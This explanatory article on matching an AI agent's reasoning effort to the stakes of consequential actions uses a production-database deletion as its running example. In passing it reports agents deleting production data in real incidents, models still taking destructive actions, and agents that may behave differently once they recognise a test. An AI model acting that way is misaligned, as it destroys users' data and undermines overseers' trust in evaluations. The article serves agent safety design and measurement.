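All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. An incomplete plan tended to be worse than no plan, and GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation. Repeating the plan every five steps raised every model's success rate. Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan loses influence as file contents and error messages pile up after it. By step 90 of the billing task, a plan from step 1 could have over 100,000 tokens after it, so the program should repeat the relevant part just before the delete.

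GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easier problems and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. An agent with the same habit might skip a planned check before a one-line delete. Adding more checks throughout the task won't necessarily help. When the plan told agents to run the existing tests at the start, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, probably because the long test output distracted it. All four models are much weaker than the strongest agents now in use, which may follow plans more reliably.

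### Seeing the whole task in advance

A plan also helps an allocator save tokens for later. Jali and colleagues tested this with a variant of TAB, the allocator that sets a budget for each part of a mathematics problem. The standard version sees only the conversation so far and the current sub-question. The variant sees every sub-question from the start. These are averages over the five mathematics test sets:

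| How the budgets are set | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4,096 tokens per sub-question | 65.3% | 11,317 |
| TAB, limit of 10,000 | 65.8% | 7,798 |
| TAB with all sub-questions, limit of 10,000 | 65.5% | 6,790 |
| Untrained model, conversation so far | 59.1% | 5,803 |
| Untrained model with all sub-questions | 59.6% | 5,940 |

The variant used 40% fewer tokens than the largest fixed budget and about an eighth fewer than standard TAB, with almost the same accuracy. The untrained model gained almost nothing from seeing the sub-questions, so foresight seems to help only an allocator trained to use it. Jali and colleagues kept the list of sub-questions fixed, while an agent's plan can change with every tool result, and they leave agents with tools to future work.

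If the plan for the billing task includes a delete at step 90, an allocator could reserve 2,000 tokens for it. But TAB's reward doesn't account for stakes, so the plan also has to mark which steps are consequential.

### Marking a step and its conditions

When the agent writes the plan, it can mark each step that could do lasting damage and list what must be true before that step runs. For the production delete, the conditions might be these:

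| Condition | How the program or agent checks it |
|---|---|
| The connection leads to the intended database | Read the address from the live connection |
| A recent backup exists | Query the backup service |
| Each pair of records describes one person | Compare names and dates of birth |
| The user has approved the deletion | Find the approval in the user's own messages |

The plan doesn't have to predict the answers. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a plan can require the agent to have observed a particular status, and the program checks the observed value before making the call.

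In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a controller that applies such checks according to an action's consequences. A model proposes plans for a robot maintaining a base on the Moon, and a separate program carries them out. The program treats an action as irreversible if the robot can't return to the earlier state using reversible actions. For example, pulling a module out of a unit that still has power ruins the connector.

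The program records each fact as true, false or undecided. Only trusted starting knowledge and measurements can settle a fact, so the planner's output and the inventory record don't count. The program takes reversible actions based on the planner's assumptions. Before an irreversible action, it finds the set of measurements that takes the least effort and will settle every undecided condition, and it acts only if all the conditions hold.

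By concentrating its checks on irreversible actions, this controller avoided hazardous actions in all 21,000 simulated trials with accurate measurements. A rule that always acted on assumptions took hazardous actions in 7% of trials. The controller's median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 for a rule that verified the conditions before every action. Huang and colleagues were controlling measurements, not reasoning tokens, but the trade-off between safety and delay is the same.

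A marked plan also lets people intervene. *Osprey* (2025), a framework for agents that operate particle accelerators, produces the complete plan before any tool call, and operators can approve, edit or reject each step. But someone who approves "delete the duplicates" at step 1 hasn't seen the 412 records. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) accordingly separates a plan from permission to execute it, and notes that changing an approved plan may require a new decision.

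### How marks fail

The list of conditions can be incomplete because the agent writes it too early. At step 1, the agent may not know that two people in a household can share an email address. It might then require only the right database and a recent backup, and both checks would pass even if the delete was wrong. The lunar controller has the same weakness, since it can verify only the conditions someone has declared. The agent should review the conditions once it has the list of duplicates.

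A mark can also disappear when the plan changes. Suppose the agent finds at step 60 that the company already has a script called "merge_customers" and replaces the step "delete the duplicates" with "run merge_customers", which deletes the same records. If the mark was attached to the old step, the new step may not have it. Developers can reduce this risk by attaching the mark to an effect, such as any change to production customer data, and having the agent reassess the marks whenever it revises the plan.

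Some dangerous steps never appear in a plan. The PocketOS agent, for example, decided to delete a volume only after it ran into a credential problem. A program could treat any state-changing call outside the plan as consequential until the agent has checked the call's target.

Marking steps in the plan has one advantage over judging them at the last moment. If the plan marks "delete from production" at step 1, the check still happens even if the agent wrongly believes at step 90 that it is on the test copy. But if the plan includes a supposedly harmless trial on the test copy and the connection actually leads to production, the trial is not checked because the plan didn't mark it.

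Because of these gaps, a developer should keep a separate trigger as well, which may catch steps that the plan fails to mark.

### Code and screens

Planning quickly and revising later suits most coding work because version control lets an agent undo bad edits, and failed tests often show that the plan needs to change. The exceptions, such as deleting production data or publishing a package, usually involve recognisable commands or tools that can be marked for careful deliberation.

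Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a harder job because the same kind of click can open a menu, send a message or buy something, and neither the click nor its position shows which. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) predicts that open computer environments will mix routine operations with rare high-stakes decisions more than current tests do.

Plans for these agents also change often. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a managing model had to replan at least once in most tasks on every benchmark except OSWorld. The paper attributes much of the improvement over single agents to continuous replanning and to running several agents in parallel.

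Replanning after every click is slow, so some systems wait for a sign of trouble. *OSExpert* (2026) uses a small model to write the whole plan in one pass and returns to ordinary planning if execution fails. *Plover* (2026) proposes a repair when it detects a lack of progress, such as repeated actions that barely change the screen. An agent could still make a wrong purchase without first triggering either signal, because the click works and the screen changes as expected.

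A plan should mark any click that submits an order, and the agent should read the button's label and the total before making that click. A step such as "click the button at the bottom right to continue" will place the order by mistake if the site has since removed a review page and that button now submits the order. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds a check in which a planner and an actor interpret the same screen separately. If their interpretations differ, both examine the screen again before the action runs. This check does not stop the order if both misread the button in the same way.

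## When delay makes an action riskier

Longer reasoning before a consequential step can be riskier when the delay itself adds to the loss. For example, an agent that reads the total on an order page and then reasons for 20 seconds may click after the shop has raised the price. In the billing task, waiting has so far taken up only a worker's time, because we assumed that nothing else changes while the agent thinks.

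### How waiting causes loss

An agent's observations can go out of date before it acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that after a browser agent reads a page, scripts, timers and network responses keep changing it while the model takes seconds or longer to choose an action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that click on screen coordinates. If a dialog box opens between the screenshot and the click, the click can land on a different button.

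During a delay, a deadline can pass or a login session can expire. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), two agents negotiated a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. They often did much better when the researchers told them at each turn how much time was left. When the limit was a number of turns instead, agents closed nearly every deal.

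Delay makes an action riskier when someone else can act first. In the trading simulation in *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the agents that respond soonest to a price gap get the best prices.

Harm that has already started can also continue during a delay. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a call recorder that keeps running while a customer reads out card details. Similarly, a shop whose payment service is down keeps losing sales until someone repairs the service.

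### Adding delay to the rule

Suppose the expected loss from a wrong action is A if the agent acts at once, and falls as it reasons. After t seconds it is A × exp(−t/k), where k is the time the loss takes to fall to 37% of its starting value. If waiting costs h per second, then

total expected loss = A × exp(−t/k) + h × t

The agent should keep reasoning until another second removes less expected loss than it costs. That happens at

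best time = k × ln(A / (h × k))

or at zero if the result is negative. With A = $100 and k = 10 seconds, the first second of reasoning removes almost $10 of expected loss, and each later second removes less.

| Cost of waiting, per second | Best time | Remaining loss from error | Total cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 46 s | $1 | $4.61 | $5.61 |
| $1 | 23 s | $10 | $23.03 | $33.03 |
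| $5 | 7 s | $50 | $34.66 | $84.66 |
| $10 | 0 s | $100 | $0 | $100 |

At $10 per second, the agent should act at once. Reasoning for 23 seconds would bring the total to $240.

The production delete also has an A of $100, a 1% risk of losing $10,000. In the running example, 25 seconds of reasoning lower that risk to 0.4%, so k is about 27 seconds. The agent should delete the records without further thought only if waiting costs at least about $3.70 per second, or $13,000 an hour. None of the three accidents described earlier (Replit, Terraform and PocketOS) seems to have involved such urgency.

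The exponential curve is an assumption, and reasoning doesn't always reduce errors that smoothly. If some risk remains however long the model thinks, for example because it lacks a fact, A should include only the risk that reasoning can remove. The cost of waiting may also change over time. If it is zero before a deadline, the agent can reason until there is just enough time left to make the call. If a web page changes every 100 seconds on average and a click on an outdated page would lose $100, waiting costs about $1 per second at first.

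A model can't easily apply this formula by itself. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model has access to tokens but not to elapsed time, and that its speed depends on factors not given in the prompt, such as the hardware and the network. The program around the model should therefore track the time and give the model the amount remaining.

### Where slower reasoning loses

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested agents on three games that continue while the model thinks. In Freeway the agent crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it cooks with a partner. The researchers measured time in tokens, so the game advanced one step each time the model generated a set number of them. If the agent had no action ready, the game used a default action.

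They compared a slow planner (DeepSeek R1), a fast responder (DeepSeek V3) and AgileThinker, which runs both in parallel. The scores, from 0 to 1, are averages over the three games at medium difficulty.

| Tokens per game step | Slow planner | Fast responder | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

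On average, the slow planner falls behind the fast responder somewhere between 16,000 and 8,000 tokens per step. In Snake it was already behind at 16,000, scoring 0.40 to the fast responder's 0.48. In a check with a real clock, 8,000 tokens corresponded to about six minutes, which is slow by human standards, and the planner still lost in all three games. The outcome depends on how long the model thinks relative to how quickly the situation changes.

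The same reversal occurs with newer models and faster games. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which scores a list of options without writing any text and took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six games when each game paused for the model. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Even a short delay can make a safe move fatal. In one Snake game, a left turn was safe when Jev read the board, but its answer took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667. By the time the snake turned, it was one square further on and hit a deadly object.

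Lin and Wang measured how much of the time an application follows the right decision. GPT-6 Astra's median delay at low effort is 2.35 seconds. If the right decision changes every 10 seconds, an application that gets each answer that late follows an outdated decision 23.5% of the time, even if every answer was right when the model began. Astra was right 99.9% of the time when the researchers ignored delay. When they included it, the application followed the right decision only 49.5% of the time, on average over update intervals from half a second to eight seconds. Jev's figures were 62.4% without delay and 58.5% with it. At the eight-second interval, Astra was still well ahead with delay included, at 87.5% compared with 61.6%.

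Speed doesn't make up for poor judgement, though. Kang and colleagues varied response times by changing the size and numerical precision of Qwen2.5 models, not the length of their reasoning. In the trading simulation, speeding up the 14-billion-parameter model from 1,302 to 713 milliseconds raised its daily return from 17.2% to 26.5%. At 623 milliseconds, lower precision cut the return to 12.9%, and at 558 the model no longer worked. A smaller model lost more when it ran faster, 3.3% at 619 milliseconds and 12.9% at 394, because it made bad trades sooner. The exact optimum means little, because the simulation covers two shares on a single day and its designers chose how steeply prices worsen with delay.

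### Reasoning while something else acts

AgileThinker avoids choosing between speed and depth. Its planner reasons without interruption, and shortly before each game step, the fast model picks a move using the latest state and the planner's unfinished reasoning. The fast model needs enough time to use that reasoning. When each step had a budget of 8,000 tokens, 500 were too few for the fast model, while about 5,000 worked best in Freeway and 2,000 in the other games.

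The design requires access to the planner's reasoning, which several large providers hide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Wen and colleagues could pass on only the planner's finished answers. At 4,000 tokens per step in Freeway, this combination scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the fast version and 0.05 for the slow one.

A slow answer may also be out of date when it arrives. Lin and Wang simulated a system in which a slower GPT model corrects Jev, with a new state every second. When the slow answers could replace Jev's newer ones, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Discarding any answer based on an older state than the current decision restored accuracy to 56.7%, so at this speed the slow model added nothing. Their best pair, a fast model from Perplexity with corrections from Astra, scored 69.5% over the full range of intervals, compared with 63.4% for the fast model alone.

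If an agent can do lasting damage, the program could limit the fast process to reversible actions. During an outage, the fast process might redirect traffic to a spare server while the slow process decides whether to restore the database from a backup.

### Reasoning that can stop at any time

Cutting off a model's reasoning rarely leaves a usable answer. When Wen and colleagues stopped R1 at its token limit, it usually produced no action, and its average score was 0.01. A developer could instead have the model write a provisional action first and revise it while reasoning. The program would use the latest version when time runs out.

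Training can also teach a model when to stop. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Snake and on Frogger, another road-crossing game. The game ran during training, slowly at first and then faster. The table shows the share of Frogger games the models won on a task they hadn't trained on.

| Tokens per game step | Trained on a paused game | Fixed token limit per move | Trained on a running game |
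|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The model with a fixed limit always moved in time, but it often hit a car. The model that learned on a running game could think through several steps when that was safe and move quickly otherwise.

The model also received new observations while reasoning. In Snake, these updates raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per step, but only from 0.54 to 0.57 at 100. Updates evidently help only if the model has time to use them. In all these games a mistake loses points, so the results don't show whether a model would learn to take more care over a move that did lasting damage.

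### Preparing responses in advance

An agent can do its slow reasoning before the emergency. Wen and colleagues had R1 write a short program that chose each move. The program scored 0.96 at 16,000 tokens per step in Freeway, where a simple search finds a safe route, but only 0.23 in Snake and 0.46 in Overcooked, where good play is harder to write as code.

Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1-sol as a teacher between games. It studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused games and wrote instructions. The researchers kept the instructions only if they improved Jev's score on separate validation games. After two rounds, which cost about $24 in model fees, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19 on test games that weren't used to choose the instructions. In a one-round comparison, instructions written without any practice didn't help.

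The method can't be used on a live payment system, because the teacher has to be able to reset the environment. A developer could still have a strong model write outage procedures and rehearse them on a test copy before an outage, when delay does no harm.

### Checking again just before acting

Programmers call the gap between checking something and acting on it "time of check to time of use". In the billing task, a customer might place an order under one of the duplicate records while the agent spends two minutes deciding which to delete. The agent could then reason soundly from what it checked and still delete a record that is no longer a spare copy.

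The delete command can guard against this by including the time each record last changed, as of when the agent read it. If the database checks that time and deletes the record in a single transaction, it skips any record that has changed since. The agent can then reason for as long as it needs without acting on an old record, and only has to recheck the skipped records.

Web pages are harder to protect, because browsers offer no way to check and click as one indivisible action. The program can take a new screenshot just before the click and check that the price and the button haven't changed, but the page can still change between that check and the click. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set of defences that monitored the state, rewrote prompts and combined the check and the action in one tool. Together they reduced the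 share of trajectories vulnerable to a change between check and action from 12% to 8%.

### When holding still is dangerous

A holding action limits the loss while the agent reasons. Suppose a faulty payment service is losing $10 per second, and the agent's repair has the same A and k as before. Without a pause, the agent should act at once and accept an expected loss of $100. If pausing payments cuts the cost of waiting to $1 per second, the agent can reason for 23 seconds, for an expected loss of $33 plus whatever the pause itself costs. The pause is worthwhile if it costs less than $67. On a busy shopping day, turning away customers could easily cost more.

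Doing nothing can also cause damage. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on a paused game lost only when a car hit the frog while the model was still thinking. Even the model trained on a running game lost 19.0% of games this way at the fastest setting, compared with 11.7% from wrong moves.

A moving machine may have no safe state to wait in while a model deliberates. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates cars and small drones that continue their previous action until the model answers. That may be harmless on a straight road, but in a bend it could take the car off the road. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but it could block a fire exit.

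In software, stopping often changes something too. An agent that halts a database migration midway may leave half the records in a format the application can't read. Pausing the call recorder protects the customer's card number, but too long a pause leaves a gap in a record the company may need. Lin and Wang's main score counts both errors equally, and they note that if the consequences were unequal, the score would need to weight each error by its severity.

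A trigger should therefore mark commands that stop, pause or cancel something in a live system, as well as commands that delete something. In an emergency, the agent won't have time to reason at length about a holding action, so the plan should name one in advance, with its likely downsides and a time limit.

Asking the user to confirm is also a holding action. It is usually safe before the production delete, because deleting the duplicates can wait overnight. During an outage that costs $10 per second, waiting two minutes for the user's answer adds $1,200 to the loss.

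## Measuring whether reasoning follows consequence

A developer who has added triggers or a token reserve will want to know whether the agent now reasons more where a mistake would cost more. Total tokens and success rates can't show this. Suppose an agent completes a ten-step version of the billing task with these reasoning tokens:

| Step | Difficulty | Loss if wrong | Reasoning tokens | Share of total |
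|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight routine file reads and test runs | Low | About $1 | 200 each | 29% |
| A hard bug on the scratch branch | High | About $1 | 4,000 | 71% |
| A deletion in the production database | Low | $10,000 | 0 | 0% |

The agent did no reasoning about the deletion, which accounts for 99.9% of the possible loss. It used 5,600 tokens and gave the hardest step 20 times as many as a routine one, so its reasoning seems well matched to difficulty but not to possible loss.

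### Labelling the stakes

Reasoning tokens are fairly easy to count, but assessing the stakes of a step takes more judgement. *PRIOR* (2026), a study of how models learn to use tools, reports the number of reasoning tokens before each tool call. Anthropic's API gives a count for each request, even when the reasoning text is hidden.

One option is to label each call by whether someone can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for calls that disclose something to outsiders or that the system doesn't recognise. A call belongs in R1 if the agent could restore the earlier state exactly. This requires that a full record of that state exists, that the agent already has permission to write it back, and that nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Deleting customers from a backed-up table may not qualify,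 because the agent may lack permission to restore the backup, or a deleted customer may already have tried to log in.

Reversibility doesn't measure the size of the loss, though. Deleting the only copy of a scratch note is irreversible but loses almost nothing of value. *POLAR* (2026), which presents a method for preventing risky tool calls, scores reversibility from 0 to 1 and lowers the score if compensating for an action would leave some loss. A developer could label each action with the value at stake multiplied by the unrecoverable share. If a refund recovers 90% of a $200 order, the label would be $20.

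The most direct method is to run the wrong action in a sandbox and try to repair the damage. Waghmare and Sufi did this with files, databases and the version-control tool Git. Their draft label for a Git commit was R1, but the documented undo command failed to restore an unfinished merge. In another test, undoing a table's creation returned the database to exactly how it looked before the agent acted, but also erased a row someone had added since. For the production deletion, a developer could delete the wrong customers from a copy, restore the backup, and count the missing records and the hours spent. The developer would still have to estimate losses outside the system, such as customers who leave.

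A mistake in a read-only step can cause damage later. If the agent misreads the database address at step 3, the damage happens only when it deletes something at step 10. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats an agent's beliefs as always reversible because a program can remove them from the context. However, someone has to notice the mistake first. The developer could therefore label the stakes at the step that would do the damage, much as Lin and colleagues mark the first hazardous step, and separately record where the mistake began.

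### Disagreement between labellers

Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools from the draft registry and rated 148. His rating matched the draft for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. He put only two tools in R1, compared with 31 in the draft. He made 139 of the ratings by approving AI suggestions in batches, so the comparison doesn't measure agreement between independent people. The differences do show how much a label can depend on assumptions about whether outsiders might see the change, who could perform the recovery and whether to count possible failures.

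Labellers should therefore answer those questions separately before they estimate a loss. Two labellers who disagree about whether the agent can restore a backup can check the agent's permissions. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which has human labels for how effective each step of an agent's task was, resolved disagreements through discussion. A developer who does the same should keep the original labels and calculate the results with both the original and the agreed labels. If the conclusion changes, the labels are too uncertain to support it.

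Some disagreement is harmless because it doesn't change which step ranks highest. For example, one person might estimate that a wrong deletion would cost $2,000 and another $20,000, but both would still rank the deletion above every other step in the task.

### Four measures

The first measure is the rank correlation between reasoning tokens and stakes, after controlling for difficulty. The control is necessary because harder problems attract more tokens anyway. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of thinking, token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model. Let T be tokens, S stakes and D difficulty, and let r be the rank correlation between two of them. Then

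r(T, S given D) = (r_TS − r_TD × r_SD) / √((1 − r_TD²) × (1 − r_SD²))

The developer can estimate a step's difficulty by restarting the agent several times from the same saved state, without long reasoning, and measuring how often it makes an error. Yan and colleagues use such restarts to compare reasoning allowances.

In the ten-step example, r_TD is 0.75, r_TS is −0.75 and r_SD is −0.11. The result is −1, the lowest possible value, because the deletion got the fewest tokens of the nine easy steps. If the deletion had got 201 tokens, one more than a routine step, the result would have been +1. The measure ignores the size of the difference in tokens, and a single step can determine the result in a short trajectory. The developer therefore needs many trajectories and other measures.

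The developer should also calculate it separately for each model. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, models that used more reasoning tokens per round tended to succeed less often (a correlation of −0.70 across ten models). But when the researchers raised each model's effort level, five models improved, four stayed about the same and one got worse.

The second measure is the share of consequential steps with no reasoning. The third is the share that get at least, say, 1,000 tokens of reasoning under a fixed total budget. Without a fixed budget, an agent could score 100% by reasoning at length at every step.

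The fourth is harm avoided per token:

harm avoided per token = (p₀ − p₁) × L / reasoning tokens

The top line is the value of the reasoning from the earlier break-even rule. Suppose the agent moves 2,000 tokens from the bug to the deletion, which cuts the deletion's expected loss by $60. The original 4,000 tokens lowered the risk of error on the bug by 20 percentage points, a reduction worth $0.20. To be conservative, the second column gives the bug's remaining tokens a value of zero.

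| Measure | No reasoning before the deletion | 2,000 tokens moved to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Total reasoning tokens | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Rank correlation with difficulty | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Rank correlation with stakes, controlling for difficulty | −1 | +1 |
| Consequential steps with no reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Consequential steps caught within 5,600 tokens | 0% | 100% |
| Harm avoided per 1,000 tokens | $0.04 | $10.71 |

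The correlation with difficulty hardly changes, so a developer who looked only at that would miss the improvement.

Scoring an agent by harm avoided per token can reward it for stopping too early. If 100 tokens of reasoning before the deletion avoid $20 of expected loss and 2,000 tokens avoid $60, the shorter reasoning scores 20 cents per token and the longer scores 3 cents. But stopping at 100 tokens saves less than 4 cents in token costs and gives up $40 of avoided loss. The developer should therefore also report the total harm avoided.

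### The matched pair

The cleanest test compares two versions of one step. The developer saves the billing task just before the deletion and makes two copies, with the same list of duplicates and the same correct delete command. In one version the agent is connected to a scratch copy of the database, and in the other to a database it has every reason to think is production. The chance of getting the command wrong is the same in both, so only the loss from a mistake differs.

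The developer runs each version several times and compares every production run with every scratch run:

A = P(production run uses more tokens) + ½ × P(both use the same number)

A is 0.5 if stakes have no effect and 1 if the agent always reasons longer before the production deletion. Suppose three production runs use 0, 900 and 2,100 tokens, and three scratch runs use 0, 300 and 400. The production run is longer in six of the nine comparisons and equal in one, so A is 6.5/9, or 0.72. Unlike a ratio of averages, A isn't dominated by one very long run, and it can include runs with no reasoning.

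One pair is weak evidence about other kinds of action, so the developer should average A across many pairs. The developer should compute the margin of error by resampling whole pairs, because repeated runs of the same pair share whatever is unusual about that pair. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for 300 pairs in which the proposed tool call stays the same and one safety fact changes, such as whether a policy permits an upload.

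The results also show why the developer should measure what the agent does in ordinary work rather than ask it to rate the stakes. When asked for a verdict, GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59.4% of the unsafe calls and 0.6% of the safe ones, but when it could choose its next action freely, it made 98.3% of the unsafe calls. All six models responded less to the safety fact when choosing an action than when giving a verdict. Presenting the choice as a checkpoint made every model more sensitive to the fact, by 8.4 to 29.3 percentage points, so asking about risk can itself change the result.

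In Chen and colleagues' pairs, the safety fact changes whether the agent should go ahead. A test of whether an agent deliberates in proportion to the stakes needs pairs in which going ahead is right both times and only how serious a mistake would be changes.

### Words that announce danger

Like a large dollar figure, a word such as "irreversible" might lengthen the reasoning by itself. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), a prompt that encouraged caution led GPT-OSS-20B to write longer hidden reasoning. The developer can separate the effects of wording and stakes with four versions of the step. Suppose the average token counts are:

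| Database | Neutral wording | Warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch copy | 200 | 900 |
| Production | 300 | 1,000 |

The warning adds 700 tokens, and working in production rather than the scratch copy adds 100. The 800-token difference between production with a warning and the scratch copy without one therefore overstates the response to stakes.

Names can act as warnings too, so the developer could call the databases "cedar" and "maple", have the agent learn from a configuration file which one serves customers, and swap the names in half the pairs. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests agents in simulated companies, includes similar controls. It rewrites names, identifiers and the order of records without changing what the agent is allowed to do. In some versions it also hides the deciding evidence, so that permitted and forbidden actions look the same to the agent.

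Hiding the line that identifies the live database would be a useful check on the matched pair. The two versions should then look identical to the agent, so A should be close to 0.5. If A clearly differed from 0.5, something else would still be revealing which version involves the live database.

The developer should count read-only lookups as well as tokens. An agent working in production that checks the customers' dates of birth may write little reasoning, but it takes more care than one that writes 1,000 tokens and checks nothing.

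### What a token count leaves out

Many providers hide the reasoning text. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, could read all of Kimi-K3's reasoning and a summary of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but none from the Claude models they tested. A developer with only a token count can't tell whether the agent used 2,000 tokens before the deletion to think about shared email addresses or the wording of the final report. The signature lengths in the Claude Code user's logs are even less informative, because they only estimate the count. A count of zero just before the deletion could also be misleading, because the agent may have considered the deletion several steps earlier.

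Even visible reasoning may contain a lot of filler. Zeng and colleagues used a judge model to find text in Kimi-K3's reasoning that repeated known information or didn't advance the task, and deleted that text while the agent worked.

| Reasoning deleted | Software bugs solved (SWE-bench Verified) | Tool-use tasks solved (MCP-Atlas) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the text) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
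| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

Reasoning clearly helped, but more than 40% of it made little difference. An agent could therefore generate twice as many reasoning tokens before a deletion without examining the deletion any more carefully.

Long reasoning can also be a sign that a model is struggling. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that on visual puzzles, models' reasoning was about 2.2 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. Some of the gap arises because models reason longer and fail more often on hard puzzles, but failed attempts were still longer after Wang controlled for the puzzle. On another task, reasoning was more repetitive when the answer was wrong.

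Training the agent to score well on these measures makes filler more likely. *To Think or Not to Think* rewarded longer reasoning and found that later increases in length tended to coincide with more circular reasoning.

The developer can check whether the reasoning matters by removing it and seeing whether the next action changes. Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 next actions with the earlier reasoning in the context and 16 without it. On SWE-bench Verified, removing all the reasoning significantly changed the choice of action at 25% of turns, while removing only the reasoning marked as waste did so at 3%. This test works only for models with visible reasoning, and 16 samples are far too few to reveal an error as rare as a mistaken deletion in production.

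### Rare harms and recognised tests

Measuring a change in reasoning is much cheaper than measuring a change in harm. If the logarithm of the token count has a standard deviation of 1, which is a wide spread, about 100 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase in tokens (an A of 0.61). Those 200 runs would cost $22 at $0.11 each. Showing that the reasoning lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.4% takes the roughly 6,000 runs described earlier, which cost about $670. Even 100 runs with no wrong deletions are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

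The matched pair is therefore an easy way to test whether an agent responds to stakes, but it doesn't show whether that response prevents damage. It may not, since raising the effort level in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment barely changed how often the agent left working code alone. To measure harm avoided per token, the developer could again test only lists with shared addresses.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 mentions "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness". If suspicion affects both versions of a pair equally, it partly cancels out when they are compared. But 40 invented customers look normal in a scratch copy and fake in a supposed production database. The agent might then skip the reasoning before the production deletion because it has correctly worked out that the deletion will harm nobody.

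Both databases should therefore contain the same amount of realistic data, and the developer could build the pairs from recorded work sessions. Logs of real sessions avoid the problem altogether and are enough to calculate the share of consequential steps with no reasoning, but they rarely contain two steps that differ only in their stakes.

### What nobody seems to have published

Several published tests contain part of the necessary data. *ContextAdapt* (2026) comes close to providing the data on stakes, because it compares models' responses in matched high-stakes and low-stakes situations. In the high-stakes situations, 93.7% of responses were judged appropriate, compared with 83.4% in the low-stakes ones. The difference varied a lot across combinations of model, subject and value. It exceeded 20 points in 43 of the 144 combinations, and in five of those 43 the models did better when the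 stakes were low.

| Work | What it labels or varies | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One safety fact about a tool call | Verdicts and choice of action |
| *ContextAdapt* | High or low stakes | Appropriateness of the response |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools that change something | Whether the agent stops when it should |
| Yang and colleagues | Step number and type of action | Effort level at each step |
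| Zeng and colleagues | Useful and wasted text | Tokens at each turn |

No published benchmark seems to report both the stakes of each step and the number of reasoning tokens the agent used on it. AI companies' safety reports don't seem to either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. These findings describe the models' actions, and a model could take fewer destructive actions by learning to avoid certain commands, without reasoning any longer before the commands it does run.

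Much of the missing data would be easy to collect. A company that already tests for destructive actions could publish the token count before each state-changing call, the target of the call, two independent loss estimates and the error rate without reasoning. It could also add a version of each task that runs on a scratch copy. Outside researchers could then calculate all the measures except harm avoided per token, which would also need error rates with reasoning.
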